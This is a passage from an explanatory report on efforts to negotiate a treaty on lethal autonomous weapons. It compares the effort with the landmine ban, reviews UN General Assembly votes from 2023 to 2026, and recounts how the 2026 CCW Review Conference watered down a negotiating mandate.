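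The demands for inclusion and for a common purpose also conflict somewhat. A conference that admits only governments committed to its goal will exclude most of the states developing autonomous weapons. Docherty's team answered that any state could join by making the commitment, and said that the absence of major powers from earlier talks had shifted attention to what the majority wanted. But they also hoped for rules that would be strong partly because of "near universal acceptance", and a conference without the main developers would start far short of that.

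The proposed treaty would prohibit only systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and it would regulate the rest. Diplomats call this the two-track approach, and most CCW parties supported some version of it by July 2022. A separate negotiation on these terms therefore had wider support than one seeking a complete prohibition would have had.

Some governments had told Docherty's team privately that starting a second process might look like bad faith towards the CCW. The team tried to reassure them that the two processes could run side by side, and argued that the description of the CCW as "an appropriate framework" in its 2019 guiding principles did not rule out others.

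### How well the landmine case transfers

By the 1990s mines had been killing and maiming people for decades, and survivors could confront the negotiators in person. Carpenter observed that the harm from autonomous weapons was more speculative. Governments have banned other weapons preemptively, including blinding lasers and bullets that flatten in the body, but she says much of the push for those bans came from Russia and the Soviet Union. No great power has pushed for a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way.

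The difference was already shrinking while Williams was making her case. Liz O'Sullivan, who had resigned from an AI company over a military project, said at the New York press conference that people could build crude autonomous weapons "today", though they would not work very well. Russell wrote that such weapons were already in use in some conflicts. Their use will produce the victims and evidence the campaign lacked, but armies will also learn to rely on them.

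Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than landmines. A landmine is an object, and even so the drafters in 1997 argued over the word "primarily". Autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a missile battery. Campaigners have disagreed about whether the main objection is the danger to civilians or the indignity of death by machine, according to Carpenter, and about whether to ban all such weapons or only those that target people. The two-track approach settles part of this, but negotiators would still have to decide how much human control is "meaningful", which would reopen the arguments about existing air-defence systems.

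Members of the landmine treaty can show compliance by destroying their mines, which outsiders can count. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to the ICBL's annual *Landmine Monitor*, cited in the newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Compliance would be much harder to verify by inspecting an armed drone. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner might remove that step with a software update. A treaty could still require governments to review their weapons and report on them, but members would have to rely more on trust.

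The military value of the weapons may matter most. Antipersonnel mines were old and cheap, and many armies decided they could manage without them. Autonomous weapons attract heavy investment from the powers whose support a treaty would need. At the New York press conference, Wareham named the United States as the leader, followed by Russia and China. She said South Korea, Israel and to some extent the United Kingdom were also investing. In her Georgetown article, Williams quoted an American general, Jack Shanahan, who expected parts of a future battle to be "playing out in microseconds". She meant the quotation as a warning, but a commander who believes Shanahan will also conclude that waiting for human approval could lose the battle.

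### What a treaty does to states outside it

A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would bind mainly the governments that need it least. Supporters of a separate treaty reply that a ban changes how countries outside it behave, because it makes a weapon shameful to use and harder to sell.

The cluster munitions treaty gives the reply some support. According to Human Rights Watch, more than half of the states that stockpiled the weapons took part in the negotiations, as did two-thirds of the producers and users, so the treaty involved countries that had something to give up. Another 47 countries with stocks had not joined by 2022, but many of them were phasing the weapons out. The major powers outside the landmine treaty also largely avoided using antipersonnel mines for years, as Global Rift notes. Armies may have had other reasons to drop both weapons, and those reasons are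 difficult to separate from the stigma.

American landmine policy shows that when a state stays outside a treaty, one president can undo another's restraint. In a 2021 interview reported by Common Dreams, Williams said that President Obama had brought the United States "very close to compliance" without signing. President Trump loosened the policy, and she thought it very likely that President Biden would restore Obama's. Instead, Biden's administration announced another review and described mines as a "vital tool", which Williams called "mind-boggling".

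The market argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines. When most of the world stops buying mines, a manufacturer has little reason to keep making them. But the largest customers for autonomous weapons would probably be the armies of states that stayed out of a treaty. Some companies do worry about the stigma. Wareham recorded that in May 2019 the chief executive of Rheinmetall, the German arms manufacturer, told shareholders that the company did not make autonomous or even semi-autonomous systems. That was a statement of policy, however, and the policy could change if customers' demands changed.

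### The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

The landmine precedent looked stronger when Williams was writing than it does now. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy one million antipersonnel mines for €100 million, with production to begin in 2028. As the title suggests, the Finnish government has also been promoting international controls on AI.

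The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") attributes the Finnish decision to several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic situation. The most important was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the rest of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow this.

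These decisions weaken the argument about stigma. The ban did not restrain Russia, and Russia's conduct then persuaded five of its neighbours that they could no longer risk being members. Russia is not the only concern. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, more than in any of the previous four years. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production. The wire report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) points mainly to Myanmar's civil war and Syria, so the European withdrawals do not explain the rise.

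These events are weaker evidence against Williams's choice of forum. Russia is a party to the CCW's amended mines protocol, which governments adopted by consensus, but the protocol did not prevent the mass use of mines in Ukraine either. Any state can also withdraw from a CCW protocol. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, two fewer than in 2022, so at least three states joined while the five were leaving.

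Members of a killer robots treaty could face the same pressure much sooner. Finland and its neighbours reconsidered mines after watching a war in which their likely enemy used them. States joining a ban on autonomous weapons would be renouncing them while that enemy was still developing its own. Alliances would also complicate the choice. FOI expects the return of Finnish mines to cause problems for joint defence with Sweden, which remains in the mine ban treaty and interprets it strictly. An American ally that joined a ban on autonomous weapons would have to settle similar questions about fighting beside an army that used them.

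## The General Assembly votes and the Geneva conference of 2026

In October 2019 Wareham told reporters in New York that the UN General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by passing a resolution. Governments have brought resolutions on autonomous weapons to the Assembly every autumn since 2023, and large majorities have voted for each one, but none opened negotiations. The sponsors used them mainly to pressure the CCW, whose parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 and again did not agree to negotiate.

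States such as Austria led this push, together with Stop Killer Robots, the current name of the campaign Williams co-founded. Williams was much less prominent. The Associated Press and NPR reports on the 2026 conference quote other campaigners but not her. Her known arguments for leaving the CCW date from before 2022.

### How the Assembly can start a treaty

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, including at least 65 that are not among the CCW's 128 parties. They decide by voting, and the veto that the great powers hold in the Security Council does not apply there. Abstentions aren't counted, so a resolution needs a majority of the yes and no votes, or two-thirds of them on important questions.

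A group of governments first submits a draft resolution to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a seat. The committee votes in the autumn and recommends the text to the full Assembly, which usually votes in December. Most governments vote the same way both times, but some miss one of the votes, so the two counts differ. To open treaty negotiations, the sponsors must write a negotiating mandate into the draft and have the Assembly convene a conference to carry it out.

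The sponsors of the nuclear weapons ban took their proposal to the General Assembly. In October 2016 the First Committee approved their draft resolution, and in December the full Assembly adopted it by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The resolution convened a conference for 2017 under the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow voting. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the mandate but could not stop the talks. The conference opened in March 2017 and adopted a treaty on 7 July.

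The Assembly can also adopt a finished text that a consensus conference has failed to agree on. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international trade in conventional weapons. Within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote. Governments could do the same with a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, but only if the Geneva talks produced a complete draft.

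A General Assembly vote cannot bind a state that stays out of the resulting treaty. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations; as Computer Weekly noted, only the Security Council can pass binding ones. By October 2025, 95 states had signed the nuclear weapons ban and 74 had become parties, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state was among them. That December, 45 states voted against an Assembly resolution supporting the treaty.

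### The resolutions of 2023 to 2026

The First Committee approved Austria's first draft resolution on 1 November 2023, with 164 states in favour by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2023). The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Only 167 states recorded a vote in December, so absences probably explain much of the drop in support. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of governments and others, and it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the next year. An Italian member of the campaign welcomed the resolution but noted that it did not call for negotiations, Atlas of Wars reported. Guterres's August 2024 report drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to *Killer Robots*, a 2024 Human Rights Watch article on the votes.

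The Assembly's second resolution brought the talks to New York. The committee approved it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December with 166 votes in favour. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, had voted for it.

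The resolution set up informal consultations, open to every UN member, on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* counted 96 states in attendance and described the event as the first international meeting in New York specifically on these weapons. Delegates discussed ethics and human rights as well as the laws of war, but had no power to make decisions. Half of the UN's members attended, far fewer than had voted for the meeting. Some small missions may have lacked the staff, but voting for the meeting evidently did not guarantee that a state would do much more.

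In 2025 the sponsors turned back to Geneva, where the objectors could block a decision, although the Assembly could have outvoted them. The committee approved the sponsors' third draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing a "set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged "further exchanges" but did not schedule another meeting in New York.

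The fourth draft was firmer. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. This was a committee vote, and even this text left the negotiations to the CCW.

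In committee, the yes votes hardly changed over the four years, at 164, 161, 156 and 163. But the requests grew from collecting views to starting negotiations, so keeping the same majority was a gain for the sponsors. Those 163 states might not all vote for a treaty conference outside the CCW, because a government could support all four texts without committing itself to a treaty or offending those that wanted to stay in Geneva. The nuclear mandate had passed with only 113 votes, and one on autonomous weapons could also pass with fewer than 163. The sponsors seem to have decided not to try for political reasons rather than for lack of votes.

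### The expert group's report

The Group of Governmental Experts finished its "set of elements" in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after three years of work. The delegates agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems and on restrictions for systems that cannot comply with international law. They also affirmed that compliance requires human control and judgement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

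Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes to provisions with wide support, and the text was thinner as a result. The final version no longer referred to the design and development of the weapons. A treaty that covers only their use would leave armies free to build them. The final version also dropped ethical considerations and narrowed the relevant law from all international law to the laws of war. It no longer mentioned whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, qualities an army would need to show that a commander was really in control.

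Human Rights Watch nevertheless thought the report was a sufficient basis for negotiations. It counted 76 states that now wanted to start them, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots had not given up on the CCW either. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026), it told governments that they "must mandate negotiations" at the Review Conference.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the mandate, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The campaign wanted the one-year deadline and said governments should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

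### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. He added that many delegations saw the EU as "disruptive" and "hypocritical" for speaking strongly about Ukraine but saying relatively little about Gaza and Iran.

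By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the plan. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which advocates for a treaty, but he records the changes in wording closely.

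| When | What the draft told governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
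| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the plan in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. The majority then made one concession after another to win over Russia and the United States. By 2:00 on Saturday it had given up the promise of a binding result, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference removed both phrases and adopted the remaining text before 5:00.

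The objectors behaved differently. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while the American delegates sought a text that everyone could accept, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, NPR's *Killer Robots* reported from Geneva. Other governments argued that existing law was sufficient.

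South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany were also among the states that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

Still, the consensus rule probably decided the outcome this time. A two-thirds majority of the CCW's 128 parties is 86. Some of the 98 supporters may have been observers, who had no say in the decision, but about 90 were parties if the share was the same as among the 76 in September. A vote on a binding mandate would have been close if every party had taken part, and easier to win if some had been absent. In 2018, a vote on a ban would have failed badly.

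The states that wanted a treaty also had a veto. Any of them could have refused the final text, as the campaign had urged governments to do with weak mandates, but none did. A refusal would have left the conference with no agreement and ended the Geneva talks in the kind of open failure that preceded the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The consensus rule gives every government the same formal power, but it favours those that want no rules, because they lose little by holding out. A government that wants rules finds it hard to reject a weak mandate at four in the morning when the alternative is nothing.

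### Progress, or two more years

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that conference president Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Tired negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

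They have a case. In 2021 the parties told the expert group only to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Its new mandate is to elaborate an instrument, which could still be binding, and it has a text agreed in September to build on. The United States also accepted two years of work instead of the five it wanted, and did not get a mandate limited to voluntary guidelines. But the group's task is still to "elaborate", as it was in 2021, and each party still has a veto. Governments will have to argue again over whether the instrument is binding, and Russia or the United States can block a binding version then.

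Bonnie Docherty, who wrote Human Rights Watch's 2022 plan for a separate treaty, told the Guardian that governments could negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The Red Cross had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, and it regretted the decision to hold two more years of talks. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that the delay would let the weapons spread, since they are easy to buy or even build. Activists cited by the Associated Press said that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use.

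The dispute over who could take part pointed to another weakness of the forum. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair about the exclusion of several states outside the treaty. Egypt, an early supporter of a ban, would have had a seat and a vote at a conference convened by the General Assembly.

### Calls to move elsewhere

Løvold concluded that states serious about the weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told him that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Before the conference, Belgium had warned the General Assembly that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW. None of this is an offer to host talks, such as Canada made in 1996 and Norway made in 2006.

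The governments that might make such an offer are easier to identify than they were in 2019, when Williams called for a core group. Four of the seven that proposed the one-year mandate (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico) belonged to the core group behind the landmine treaty. Austria has also led on the subject in the General Assembly. The seven could seek a negotiating mandate there or invite willing states to a stand-alone process. But in October they proposed a CCW protocol, which doesn't show that they are ready to negotiate elsewhere.

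Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it remained blocked. He thought that what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028 would determine whether they start their own version of the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munitions ban. That gives the reluctant powers a reason to keep the Geneva talks going without letting them succeed. If the other governments wait until the end of 2028 and then need the 15 months that Docherty allows, they will not have a treaty before 2030.
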